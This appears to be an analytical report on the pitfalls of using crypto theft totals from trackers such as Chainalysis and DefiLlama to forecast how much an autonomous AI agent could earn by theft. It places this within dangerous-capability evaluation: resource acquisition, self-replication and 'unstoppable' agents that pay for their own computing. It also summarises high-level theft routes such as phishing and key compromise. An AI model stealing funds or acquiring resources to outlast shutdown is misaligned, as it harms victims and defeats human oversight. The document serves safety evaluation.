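# Methodological pitfalls in using crypto theft statistics to forecast AI agent earnings

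## From theft totals to a forecast of what an agent could earn

Crypto theft statistics are estimates of the dollar value of cryptocurrency stolen over a period, usually a year. A tracker is a firm or site that lists these thefts and adds them up, and a theft total is its sum for a period. Chainalysis, a company that traces blockchain payments, put the total for January to early December 2025 at over $3.4 billion in an analysis republished by Asia Times. DefiLlama (2026), a public data site, had listed $8.837 billion in thefts for 2026 by 28 November.

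Crypto theft totals are among the few dollar figures available for estimating how much an AI agent (a language model that works through tasks by itself, with software tools) could make by theft. A forecaster might treat the total as the size of a market and assign the agent a share. Whether that works depends on what the totals contain, and therefore on how people hold and lose tokens.

### Where tokens sit and how thieves take them

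A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Tokens on it belong to addresses, and each address derives from a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) explains that a key pair is all anyone needs to obtain an address. Nobody has to give a name, and one person may have many addresses. The private key authorises transfers, so anyone who has it can move the tokens, whether or not they own them. With rare exceptions, a transfer is final once the network has accepted it.

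People who use a personal wallet keep the private key themselves, in an app or on a device. Exchange customers leave the keys with the company and have a claim on it, as depositors do on a bank. Others place tokens in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves tokens according to its own rules. Lending pools, trading pools and bridges (which lock tokens on one blockchain and release counterparts on another) all work this way and are known collectively as decentralised finance, or DeFi. The contract pays out when a request meets its conditions, without human review. Many projects keep an administrator's key that can replace the contract's code, although Marino and Juels describe that code as unalterable once it is on the blockchain. Several of the thefts on DefiLlama's list for November 2026 began with such a key.

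Thieves steal tokens in two main ways. A code exploit uses a flaw in a smart contract to make it release tokens its designers never meant it to release. In November 2026, the DeFi project ACryptoS lost about $665,000 from 77 separate pools because its contracts were missing a check. A key compromise uses stolen or misused signing credentials, and it often starts with deceiving someone. Fortune (2025) describes North Korean hackers who messaged people with crypto and got into the wallets of those who clicked a malicious link.

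A single theft can combine these routes. At RNT Lend, also in November 2026, an attacker used an administrator's account to replace the lending contracts with versions that let anyone withdraw. Two automated trading bots then drained about $455,000 through the new code, while the administrator's account took about $500,000 more from related wallets. DefiLlama records the whole loss as one key compromise of $954,703. That is the correct total loss, but no single party necessarily took that much.

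The share of losses attributed to each route depends on how the source classifies thefts. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) attributes 43.8% of the value stolen in 2024 to compromised private keys. Halborn (2025), a security company, attributes 80.5% of that year's losses to "off-chain" incidents, a broader class in which compromised accounts are the most common and most costly kind. By either measure, a large part of the money was stolen without exploiting a flaw in a contract, so being very good at finding flaws in code would not obviously help an agent take that part.

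### How a tracker arrives at a total

The work starts with detecting a theft. Blockchains are public, so a sudden outflow from an exchange or contract is hard to miss. Chainalysis's *The 2024 Crypto Crime Report* (2024) gives this as the reason hacks are harder to hide than other crypto crime. Projects also announce their own losses. Thefts from personal wallets are harder to detect, so Chainalysis combines ledger patterns with reports from victims and industry partners, and it calls the result a lower bound.

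Analysts next list the addresses that received the tokens and follow the money. One address tends to lead to others. Burns Koven (2026), in testimony to the US Senate that draws on Chainalysis data, notes that identifying one payment to a scam operation can reveal hundreds of payments by other victims. Chainalysis counts scams separately from thefts, and its 2025 estimate for scams is far larger, at $17 billion. Its estimates of illicit activity include only addresses it has identified as illicit, so it revises past years' figures as it identifies more.

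Theft totals usually value stolen tokens at their market price when they were taken, regardless of what the thief later got for them. For example, the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost 4,502.9 bitcoin in May 2024, which Chainalysis records as $305 million, or roughly $67,700 per coin.

The entries behind a theft total vary widely. Each DefiLlama entry gives a name, a date, a technique, usually a short description, and the amount stolen if it has been disclosed. It counts as one incident, however many victims it covers. One entry covers about 300 user accounts at LUKSO, a blockchain project. Another, for $2,260, covers malicious code that reached the websites of 178 organisations. The largest, a theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026, is for $6.36 billion. Entries without an amount raise the incident count but not the dollar total. DefiLlama had 372 incidents for 2026 by late November.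 Chainalysis also counts thefts from individual wallets, and had 158,000 of those alone for 2025, so the average loss per incident varies greatly between trackers.

### Why evaluators ask what an agent could earn

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities have long counted acquiring money among them. Marino and Juels note that evaluators treat the ability to acquire resources both as a dangerous capability in its own right and as a component of self-replication, since a copy of a model needs a computer to run on. For this reason METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has checked whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tests for self-replication because it regards it as an early step towards AI that escapes human control. Past versions of OpenAI's and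 Anthropic's safety frameworks also tracked self-replication. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems able to acquire, manage and spend resources form a qualitatively new class of AI.

The extreme case is an agent that nobody can shut down and that may have its own wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review from an academic research group called the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts, calls these "unstoppable autonomous agents". It connects them to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with quite different goals to seek resources and self-preservation as means to those goals. How much such an agent can earn matters as much as whether it can earn at all, because an agent that earns less than its computers cost stops when the money runs out.

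Cryptocurrency is the usual example because account holders face few requirements. Allen and colleagues list the relevant features: transfers are irreversible, anyone can open an account and move funds without registration or identification, and programs can settle payments. They also cite tests in which models completed many of the steps towards copying themselves onto outside machines but struggled with identity checks, which a bank would also impose. Marino and Juels acknowledge that this freedom has limits. Exchanges that turn tokens into ordinary money can require identification, and issuers can freeze the main stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar).

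A forecast built on theft totals also leaves out the other ways an agent could make money. Marino and Juels mention trading, betting on prediction markets and issuing new tokens, as well as exploiting faulty contracts. In their best-known case, which involved no theft, an agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet that held a joke token and promoted the token until the agent's holding was worth over $1 million.

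Marino and Juels do not estimate in dollars what an agent could earn, and neither do Allen and colleagues in their discussion of unstoppable agents. Tests in which models attack contracts on a copy of a blockchain produce dollar figures, but no real money moves in them. Theft totals have the advantage of recording losses from real targets whose owners were trying to keep their tokens.

### The inference and its four premises

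Written out, the naive inference is a single multiplication:

earnings = share × theft total

Suppose a forecaster guesses that an agent could get 1% of the crypto stolen in a year. Based on Chainalysis's total for 2025, that would be $34 million. For 2026, the forecast depends on when the total is checked. On 29 October, DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* (2026) page showed $2.372 billion across 320 incidents, so the agent's 1% was $23.7 million. By 28 November, the same 1% was $88.4 million, almost four times as much. Nearly all of the increase came from the Binance theft, which the site had not yet listed in October.

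Published forecasts that state this calculation are hard to find. The closest is a remark that Ryan Kirkley, chief executive of Global Settlement Network, made at an industry conference in August 2026, reported in The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026). He said of today's thefts from bridges, compared with what agents might do, "It's pennies. It's nothing." In The Block's account, he gave no sum, share or time period. He argued that a person worth $20,000 used to be too much trouble to hack, but that an agent can go after everyone.

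Kirkley uses current thefts as a yardstick and expects AI to exceed it, which is close to the opposite of assuming that agents take a fixed share. The remark also fits poorly with the data. Chainalysis counted at least 80,000 victims of personal-wallet theft in 2025, who lost $713 million in total, or at most about $8,900 each on average. Thieves were already targeting people of modest means in large numbers. Agents may well make such attacks cheaper, but Kirkley's remark gives no basis for estimating how much.

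Inferring what an agent could earn from theft totals is better treated as a tempting shortcut than as an established method. The inference rests on four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. *The total measures what thieves took.* A tracker can miss thefts, include losses that were not thefts, or count the same money twice. The incidents without an amount on DefiLlama's list are a small, visible case of the first problem.

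2. *What thieves took is what they could spend.* DefiLlama puts the LUKSO theft at $496,000. The thief exchanged the tokens for ether, another cryptocurrency, worth about $95,000.

3. *Past totals and averages predict the next period.* One theft, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, made up $1.5 billion of that year's $3.4 billion. A year without such a theft looks like a different market.

4. *A new attacker gets a share of the same total.* This treats stolen money as a pool of fixed size that attackers divide among themselves. A newcomer might instead add to the pool, as Kirkley expects, or find that others have already emptied the easy targets.

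Another weakness of the formula is that the trackers' data doesn't supply the share. Trackers publish what victims lost, but they seldom know how many people tried to rob them. Even when they name a culprit, that culprit's share is not much help in forecasting what a newcomer could earn. Chainalysis attributes 61% of the money stolen from crypto platforms in 2024 to North Korean hackers ($1.34 billion of $2.2 billion, in 47 of 303 incidents). They are a state-backed operation that places its own workers inside the companies it robs, so it would be odd to expect a newcomer to match their share. There is no comparable figure for attackers who tried all year and stole nothing.

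### The quantity a forecaster needs

What the evaluator's question calls for is the net money that one additional agent, or a stated number of agents, would obtain in a stated period. For a given group of agents and a given period:

net money obtained = realised value of their thefts − cost of their attempts

A theft total doesn't show realised value, which is what the thief can spend after price changes, failed sales, freezes, returns and laundering costs. It also leaves out the cost of both failed and successful attempts, including computing time and tools.

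"Additional" means that the other attackers are still active. Some of what the agent steals would then have been stolen by someone else anyway, so its earnings can exceed the increase in total theft. The forecast has to state the number of agents because earnings may not grow in proportion to it. If ten copies of one model find the same flaw in the same contract, the tokens can still be stolen only once. The forecast also has to state a period so that earnings can be compared with computing costs, which are billed monthly.

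The earnings worth forecasting may also be very small compared with the trackers' totals. An agent that cleared a few thousand dollars a month after costs might be able to keep renting a server, and thefts on that scale would barely change a total of $8.8 billion.

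## What counts as a crypto theft

Trackers define theft differently, so a theft total cannot be assumed to measure what thieves took. Eight totals for 2025 range from $2.72 billion to $4.04 billion, although all eight include the same large theft from Bybit. They differ mainly in whether they also count money individuals lost through deception and money developers took from their own investors.

### Eight totals for 2025

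Two trackers report the highest total, $4.04 billion, but they count different things. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) includes $598 million taken from personal wallets and $524 million from exit scams, or rug pulls, in which developers raise money for a project and disappear with it. PeckShield, a security company, adds $1.37 billion in scams to $2.67 billion in hacks, according to Coinspeaker's *2025 Crypto Theft Hits Record $4B, Hacks Still Dominate* (2026). Hacken (2025), another security company, reports $4.00 billion, including $952 million from phishing (tricking people into giving up their keys or approving a transfer) and $317 million from exit scams.

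The lower totals leave much of this out. SlowMist's *2025 Blockchain Security and AML Annual Report* excludes individual users' losses. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* counts hacks separately from fraud, which it estimates at about $35 billion. DefiLlama has the lowest total, which Frances (2026) compares with CertiK's. CertiK's *Hack3d* report for 2025 covers "hacks, scams, and exploits", including $723 million in phishing. Chainalysis's total, from the analysis in Asia Times, includes thefts from personal wallets but not scams.

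The last column of the table takes each tracker's total and subtracts whatever it reports for phishing, scams, exit scams and personal wallets.

| Tracker | Total for 2025 | Period | Scope | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Ledger | $4.04 billion | Full year | Hacks, personal wallets ($598 million), exit scams ($524 million) | $2.92 billion |
| PeckShield | $4.04 billion | Full year | Hacks, scams ($1.37 billion) | $2.67 billion |
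| Hacken | $4.00 billion | To late December | Hacks, phishing ($952 million), exit scams ($317 million) | $2.74 billion |
| Chainalysis | $3.41 billion | To early December | Services, personal wallets ($713 million) | $2.70 billion |
| CertiK | $3.35 billion | Full year | Hacks, exploits, scams, including phishing ($723 million) | $2.63 billion |
| SlowMist | $2.94 billion | Full year | Security incidents, without individual users' losses | $2.94 billion |
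| TRM Labs | $2.87 billion | Full year | Hacks and exploits, with fraud counted separately | $2.87 billion |
| DefiLlama | $2.72 billion | Full year | Incidents on its public list | $2.72 billion |

The gap between the highest and lowest figures shrinks from $1.32 billion to about $0.3 billion, so scope explains most of the disagreement. The subtraction is rough because phishing victims can be companies as well as individuals, and CertiK's remainder may still contain exit scams. The Bybit hack makes the trackers look more consistent than they are because it adds $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion to every total. Without it, the remainders range from about $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

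Part of the remaining difference between totals arises because trackers report different amounts for the same theft. For the January 2025 theft from the exchange Phemex, SlowMist reports $69.1 million and Hacken reports $85 million. Cut-off dates also affect the totals. On 19 December 2025, someone lost $50 million by sending it to a scammer's address that closely resembled a familiar one. Hacken includes that loss, but it came too late for Chainalysis's total.

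The trackers disagree much more about the number of incidents than about total losses. TRM Labs counts nearly 150 incidents for the year, while dividing CertiK's total by its average loss gives about 630. Because their dollar totals are within 20% of each other, their average losses are far apart, at $19.5 million for TRM Labs and $5.3 million for CertiK. A forecaster who multiplies the average loss by a guess at how many thefts an agent could manage would get an estimate almost four times as high with TRM Labs' figure as with CertiK's.

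### Personal wallets and the restated total for 2024

A tracker can also revise its total for a past year. In February 2025, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* put the amount stolen in 2024 at $2.2 billion. By December, Chainalysis had raised its 2024 figure to $3.38 billion, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). Thefts from personal wallets made up 44% of the new figure, or about $1.5 billion.

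It looks as if Chainalysis simply added personal wallets to a total that had covered only services (exchanges, DeFi projects and other platforms). The arithmetic does not quite fit:

$3.38 billion × (1 − 0.44) ≈ $1.9 billion

If the original $2.2 billion had included no thefts from personal wallets, removing those thefts should leave at least $2.2 billion, but the remainder is about $0.3 billion lower. The original figure may have included some personal-wallet thefts, or Chainalysis may have later lowered its estimate for services. Late discovery is an unlikely reason, since it normally raises totals. Chainalysis' *2025 Crypto Crime Mid-Year Update* (2025) reports that the $2.17 billion stolen from services in the first half of 2025 was already more than in all of 2024. The 2024 figure for services was therefore below $2.17 billion, which is consistent with either explanation.

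The restatement makes a large difference to the trend. Comparing the February figure for 2024 with the December figure for 2025 gives a 55% rise in theft, while comparing the two December figures gives a rise of about 1%. Within that nearly flat total, thefts from personal wallets fell by half, while all other thefts rose by about 43%, to $2.70 billion, largely because of Bybit.

Restating the total also changes attackers' shares. North Korea's share of the 2024 total falls from 61% to 40%, because the total rose while Chainalysis's estimate of what North Korean hackers stole stayed the same. A forecaster who used the most successful attacker's share as an upper limit for an agent would have to lower the limit by a third, even though the estimate of that attacker's thefts had not changed.

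The personal-wallet category mixes very different crimes. Chainalysis counted nearly three times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2022, which it attributes mostly to wider use of crypto, and the average loss in 2025 was about $4,500. Hacken, however, describes a case in which a thief persuaded an elderly American to hand over access to a wallet and stole $330 million in bitcoin, more than a third of Hacken's phishing total. An agent might be suited to stealing a few thousand dollars from each of many people but not to spending weeks on one very rich person, or the reverse.

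### Cases that test the definition

Few trackers publish rules detailed enough to settle a doubtful case. For *Mapping the DeFi Crime Landscape* (2023), Carpentier-Desjardins, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues collected 3,712 entries from three public lists, including SlowMist's. They found no thorough published method for any of the lists, so they had to write their own rules. After checking the entries, they kept only 1,141. The largest group they removed was 1,859 warnings about suspicious projects from which nobody had yet lost money.

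In November 2026, thieves stole ordinary money from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French banking group. The case entered crypto theft data because they converted the money into crypto. Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues removed thefts of this kind, in which DeFi only helped with the laundering. TRM Labs likewise excludes crimes that begin in ordinary money from its estimate of illicit crypto volume. Chainalysis normally does the same, but makes exceptions when it can confirm a crime from outside evidence. Including Arkéa makes sense in a study of how criminals use crypto, but much less in an estimate of how much crypto there is to steal, because the bank's money was never on a blockchain until the thieves put it there.

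The case of Mango Markets, a DeFi exchange, raises the question of whether a theft has to be a crime. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of the exchange's token and borrowed about $110 million against positions that had gained value as a result. The exchange's contracts worked as written. He called this a profitable trading strategy, and returned about $67 million after the exchange's token holders voted on it. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but the trial judge threw out the verdict in May 2025, ruling that prosecutors had brought the commodities charges in the wrong district and had not proved that he made a false statement, as wire fraud requires.

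Lists of crypto hacks routinely include Mango Markets, even though it may not have been a crime. That is probably the right choice for a forecast of an AI agent's earnings, because anyone who understood the exchange's published rules well enough could have taken the money, and the forecast is about that skill. A forecast limited to crimes would leave out some of the money such an agent could get.

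Exit scams are clearly dishonest, but the thieves are the people running the project. In the data of Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues, DeFi projects were the perpetrators in 41% of cases, mostly through exit scams, but these cases caused only 17% of the losses. An agent could run an exit scam without finding a flaw in anyone's code, but it would have to attract investors first.

Phishing of individuals blurs the line between theft and fraud. The victim who sent $50 million to a lookalike address in December 2025 never lost control of the wallet. Hacken counts that loss as phishing. Global Ledger calls this kind of loss address poisoning and includes it in its total for hacks. TRM Labs classifies a similar trick, in which an impostor persuades people to transfer money, as a scam and excludes it from its total for hacks.

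In some recorded thefts, the attackers gained nothing. In June 2025, a group hostile to the Iranian government broke into Nobitex, an Iranian exchange, and sent about $100 million in tokens to addresses from which nobody can retrieve them. SlowMist ranks this among the ten largest incidents of the year. Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues would have excluded it, since they removed every event without a profit motive. The loss mattered to Nobitex's customers, but an AI agent carrying out the same attack would have earned nothing.

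The Coldcard case is hard to classify because the flaw was in a product, not a blockchain contract. A Coldcard is a device that holds a bitcoin owner's private keys. Thieves exploited a flaw in its firmware, the software built into the device, to steal from its users. A headline that ran beside CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) put the early losses at 594 bitcoin from 500 addresses. Frances later ranked the case among the ten largest hacks since January 2025. A tracker that leaves out individual users' losses could reasonably exclude it entirely, while Chainalysis could count it as hundreds of personal-wallet thefts.

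The Coldcard case also blurs the distinction between code exploits and key compromises. It would be an infrastructure attack under TRM Labs' definitions, which put private keys and wallet systems in that category. But the underlying mistake was in software, and Coldcard's maker publishes the firmware's source code, so an agent that could only read code might have found the mistake.

### Which thefts an agent could commit

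Which thefts a forecaster should count depends on what the agent can do, so the split by method matters more than the total. Blockaid, a security company, recorded $1.1 billion stolen in 212 incidents in the first half of 2026. CryptoPotato reports that misused keys accounted for about $790 million of that. Attacks on code made up nearly four in five incidents but brought in a small part of the money.

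CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) report has the same pattern for the same six months. The last row of this table is CertiK's total minus the three named categories.

| Method | Stolen | Incidents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet compromise | $445 million | 33 | $13.5 million |
| Phishing | $366 million | 63 | $5.8 million |
| Code flaws | $152 million | 204 | $0.7 million |
| Everything else | $353 million | 44 | $8.0 million |

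Code flaws make up 59% of CertiK's incidents, or 73% if phishing is left out, which is close to Blockaid's share. The dollar losses for keys and wallets differ more, at $790 million for Blockaid and $445 million for CertiK. Most of that gap is probably due to differences in how the two companies classify thefts. CertiK names two thefts, from the DeFi projects Kelp DAO ($291 million) and Drift ($285 million), as the main causes of its wallet losses. Together they come to $576 million, more than the whole category, so at least part of that money must be counted elsewhere in CertiK's figures. Adding either theft to the $445 million would bring it to more than $730 million, closer to Blockaid's figure.

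Security firms classify even the best-documented theft differently. TRM Labs calls Bybit's loss an infrastructure attack, Hacken calls it an access control failure, Global Ledger a malicious approval and CertiK a supply chain attack. None of the four attributes it to a flaw in a smart contract. SlowMist traces the loss to the cloud systems of Safe, a company whose wallet software Bybit used. It found that the attackers had altered the web page there that users managed their wallets through.

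An agent whose only skill is finding flaws in smart contracts could not have robbed Bybit or CoinDCX, even if it were better at this than any person alive. CoinDCX, an Indian exchange, lost $44 million in July 2025. According to SlowMist, the attackers offered one of its engineers a well-paid part-time job and used the offer as a pretext to infect the engineer's computer with malware that captured login details. When thefts like these dominate a total, the total can double without any more money becoming available to an agent that only reads contracts. It can also fall while faulty contracts become more lucrative.

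For that agent, losses from code exploits are a better starting point, although trackers disagree about those too. For 2025, TRM Labs reports $350 million, plus another $277 million in what it calls protocol attacks. Hacken reports $512 million and Global Ledger $862 million. The forecaster who gave an agent 1% of Chainalysis's total arrived at $34 million. The same 1% of code exploit losses is between $3.5 million and $8.6 million. The 1% is still a guess, but it now applies to money that someone obtained with the skill the agent has.

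The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Coldcard's flaw was in code, as are many of the weaknesses that let intruders into a company's ordinary computers. An agent that can break into those computers could carry out some of the thefts classed as key compromises without deceiving anyone.

The calculation changes much more if the agent can also deceive people. In CertiK's figures for early 2026, wallet compromise and phishing together brought in more than five times as much as code flaws. Such an agent could also run scams, which most theft totals omit or only partly cover. TRM Labs estimates 2025 fraud at $35 billion, about 12 times its total for hacks. A theft total may therefore be far too narrow a basis for forecasting this agent's earnings, even though it is too broad for an agent that only reads contracts.

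TRM Labs reports that AI-enabled scam activity rose by roughly 500% in a year, as language models helped scammers work across languages and software for faking voices and video made impersonation cheaper. This increase is evidence that AI is useful to people who run scams, but it doesn't measure how much an agent working alone would make.

Not every attacker who can deceive people has the same access to the money lost through deception. Four incidents accounted for about 85% of the phishing losses CertiK recorded in the first half of 2026, leaving roughly $55 million across the other 59. For stolen credentials, Hacken attributes about nine in ten dollars lost through access control failures in 2025 to North Korean groups, whose methods include fake job interviews. The largest category of theft would be relevant to an agent's earnings only if the agent could sustain deceptions of that kind,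 often against companies that now expect them.

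## Which thefts get recorded

Even with an agreed definition of theft, a tracker can list only the thefts that somebody noticed and made known. Reporting bias is the difference between the thefts that happened and those that were listed. Theft totals are too low when victims stay silent, small losses fall below a cut-off, or analysts find thefts years late or never identify the addresses involved. Uncorrected early estimates and security companies' interest in large numbers can make totals too high. Lists also leave out failed attacks, which matters more for an earnings forecast than any error in the total.

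### Small thefts and silent victims

Most of the missing thefts are probably small. The catalogue of hacks that accompanies Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) generally leaves out losses below $100,000. That cut-off would exclude nearly all of the 158,000 personal-wallet thefts that Chainalysis counted in 2025. They totalled $713 million, so at most 7,130 of them (4.5%) could have reached $100,000.

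Some victims never report a theft. A company may fear that customers will withdraw their money, and an individual may see no point in reporting a transfer that nobody can reverse. Investigators sometimes uncover many such losses at once. In November 2026 the FBI attributed $400 million in thefts over 18 months to a single North Korean scheme, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). The article doesn't break the total down by victim, so it is unclear how much of it trackers had already counted.

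Other thefts are recorded, but late. In about 76% of the 2025 hacks that Global Ledger analysed, the thief had moved the funds before the hack was publicly reported. A total checked soon after a period ends will therefore miss some of the last thefts in that period.

Large thefts are more likely to be recorded than small ones, so reporting bias can make the total too low and the average too high. The figures in this table are invented.

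| Size of each theft | Number of thefts | Chance of being recorded | Number recorded | Actual sum | Recorded sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 million | 100 | 60% | 60 | $100 million | $60 million |
| $20 million | 10 | 100% | 10 | $200 million | $200 million |
| All | 1,110 | | 120 | $310 million | $260.5 million |

The recorded total is 16% too low. The recorded average is $2.17 million per theft, while the true average is about $279,000, so the list overstates it almost eightfold. In general:

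recorded average = true average + Cov(chance of being recorded, size) ÷ average chance of being recorded

The covariance is positive whenever larger thefts tend to be more likely to be recorded. The size of the resulting error depends on the forecaster's method. Assuming that an agent takes 1% of the recorded total gives $2.6 million, instead of the $3.1 million that 1% of the total for all thefts would give. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 1% guess. Multiplying the recorded average by 20 successful thefts gives $43 million, while using the average of all thefts, recorded or not, gives $5.6 million.

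### The LuBian bitcoin

One of the largest known losses stayed off the lists for more than four years, contrary to the assumption in the example that every very large theft gets recorded. On 28 December 2020, about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.5 billion, left addresses belonging to LuBian, a mining pool with sites in China and Iran. (A mining pool is a group of people who combine their computers to earn new bitcoin by processing transactions.) Neither LuBian nor whoever took the coins announced the loss. Arkham (2025), a company that analyses blockchain data, was the first to report it, on 2 August 2025.

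The transfer had always been visible on the blockchain, but a thief's payment looks the same there as an owner's, so a large outflow is recorded as a theft only when someone complains or an analyst works out what happened. Arkham relied mainly on what LuBian did next. On 31 December, LuBian moved its remaining coins to new addresses. It also attached messages to small payments, asking whoever held the missing coins to return them. The messages took 1,516 transactions and cost 1.4 bitcoin to send, which Arkham takes as a sign that they really came from LuBian. Arkham also found that LuBian seemed to have generated its private keys by a method that made them guessable.

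The US government turned out to have the coins. On 14 October 2025, US prosecutors filed the Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025), a lawsuit to forfeit 127,271 bitcoin that the government already held. They allege that the coins came from fraud and money laundering by Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, which they accuse of running scam compounds with forced labour. The department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* adds that Chen personally held the private keys, and values the coins at about $15 billion. Chen denies the charges.

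These are almost certainly the coins Arkham had written about. The two amounts differ by 155 bitcoin, or about 0.1%. Prosecutors also trace newly mined bitcoin into a LuBian address up to 28 December 2020, the date Arkham gives for the loss. But they don't explain who moved the coins or how, and write only that the coins were "subsequently transferred" to other addresses and are now in US custody.

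Because of that silence, there are several accounts of what happened. Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Orchestrating $13 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025) reports that China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center blamed a "state-level hacker operation" led by the United States. The center argues that an ordinary criminal would not have left the coins alone for so long. Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) cites a finding by the blockchain analysis company Elliptic that the coins did not move until June 2024. But a thief afraid of being traced might also have waited, so the delay is weak evidence. Another theory is that a well-meaning hacker took the coins and gave them to the US authorities. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Bloomberg that the incident could have been a hack, an internal theft or a government operation.

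Representatives of both LuBian and Chen have told the court that someone hacked LuBian. Chen has an interest in that account because it draws attention to how the government obtained the coins. On 10 March 2026 his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the forfeiture case and to make the government explain the seizure. Prosecutors replied that he has no standing in the case. Dozens of other parties claim the bitcoin, including people with court judgments against Iran for sponsoring terrorism. They argue that the coins were mined in Iran with the regime's backing, a connection prosecutors call tenuous.

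Adding LuBian would transform any tracker's total for 2020. Suppose a tracker had originally recorded $500 million for that year:

$0.5 billion + $3.5 billion = $4.0 billion

Adding LuBian's loss makes the 2020 total eight times as large. Chainalysis's $3.41 billion for 2025 would be an almost sevenfold rise over the uncorrected 2020 total, but a fall of about 15% from the corrected one. There would still be a fall if the uncorrected total were not exactly $500 million, because LuBian's loss alone is larger than Chainalysis's total for 2025.

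Whether to include LuBian depends on what the total is for. LuBian apparently lost control of the coins without agreeing to it, so a measure of victims' losses should probably include them. But if a government took them, no thief earned anything. A forecaster would do better to show 2020 both with and without LuBian. Some coverage still leaves out the case. In December 2025, four months after Arkham's disclosure, Fortune described the $1.4 billion theft from Bybit as the biggest crypto hack in history.

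LuBian's silence is also easier to understand if the prosecutors are right about Chen, because the owner of criminal proceeds can hardly go to the police. Other people who hold criminal proceeds may also have had some stolen and not reported it. We can't estimate how much from the lists.

### Estimates that grow as analysts find more addresses

Late discovery usually happens more gradually, as analysts connect more addresses to criminals. Chainalysis first estimated that illicit addresses received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* raised that estimate to $46.1 billion. The total includes payments to scammers and to organisations under sanctions, so it doesn't measure theft alone.

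It would therefore be wrong to assume that theft totals also nearly double within a year. An exchange that loses customers' money usually has to explain itself quickly, whereas a criminal organisation may receive payments for years before anyone identifies its addresses. Thefts from personal wallets, which are harder to detect, are more exposed to late revision. (Chainalysis's higher theft total for 2024 is a different matter, which a change of scope probably explains.)

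Gradual discovery also distorts trends, because the newest year's total has had the least time to grow. Chainalysis's first estimate of illicit inflows for 2024 was $40.9 billion, which is 11% below its revised figure for 2023 but 69% above its first estimate for 2023. Chainalysis expected 2024 to turn out to be a record year. A forecaster looking for a trend in any total that relies on identifying addresses should compare estimates made equally soon after the year they describe.

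### Figures that come out too high

Many of the companies that publish theft totals also sell protection against theft, so a large total is good advertising. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) cites earlier research by Anderson and colleagues, who noted that security vendors and law enforcement agencies have an interest in reporting too much or too little. Outsiders can check the size of a transfer on the blockchain, which limits how far anyone can exaggerate a crypto hack. The eight totals for 2025 are also fairly close after adjusting for differences in scope. Their publishers may still prefer a broad scope, and outsiders cannot easily check losses that only victims reported.

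A finding can be correct even when the firm publishing it has a commercial interest. Arkham gained publicity by announcing the largest theft ever, and court filings have since supported the main facts. Publishing too quickly may be a more common source of error. In April 2026, members of the crypto projects Alchemix, Trading Strategy and Yearn Finance called PeckShield's alerts "reckless", according to Protos. They said the alerts implied that their products were at fault, when the losses came from other people's contracts. Blaming the wrong project in this way does not necessarily change the total recorded as stolen.

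First estimates of the amount can also be wrong. In September 2025 an attacker robbed a user of Venus, a DeFi lending project. Digital Money Box's *Venus Protocol Recovers $13.5 Million From Hackers* explains that the loss was first reported as $27 million but was $13.5 million after subtracting the user's existing debts. MEXC's *DeFi Platform Venus Protocol Halted After $27M Hack* (2026), published four months later, still gives the higher figure and describes the investigation as ongoing. A list compiled from pages like this would record twice the actual loss and might put it in the wrong year.

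Much larger overestimates are possible when researchers survey a sample of people and scale up the answers. Florêncio and Herley describe a survey of 1,000 people who stand for a population of 200 million. Each dollar that a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national estimate:

$50,000 × (200,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = $10 billion

One person who invents a $50,000 loss therefore adds $10 billion to the estimate of cybercrime losses. Honest answers from other people cannot cancel the error, because reported losses have no upper limit but cannot fall below zero. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers from an identity theft survey of almost 5,000 people. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

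Surveys can also exaggerate the number of victims. If victims are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is. Florêncio and Herley found that a 2007 phishing survey by Gartner, a research company, gave a victim rate about ten times as high as estimates from other methods.

Trackers mostly avoid this problem because they add up individual incidents, so an invented loss of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to the total. The survey critique is therefore a reason to distrust many general estimates of cybercrime, but it does not show that crypto theft totals are inflated to the same degree. The problem returns if a forecaster scales up from a few incidents. Multiplying the average proceeds from ten incidents by 10,000 agents counts each incident 1,000 times, so a $1 million error in one entry becomes a $1 billion error in the forecast.

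### Successes without attempts

Even with all these errors corrected, the statistics would cover only successful thefts. They would leave out failed attempts, the cost of the work and, usually, what happened to the attackers afterwards, such as an arrest. Judging a line of work only by the people who succeeded at it is called survivorship bias, and it makes theft look more profitable than it is.

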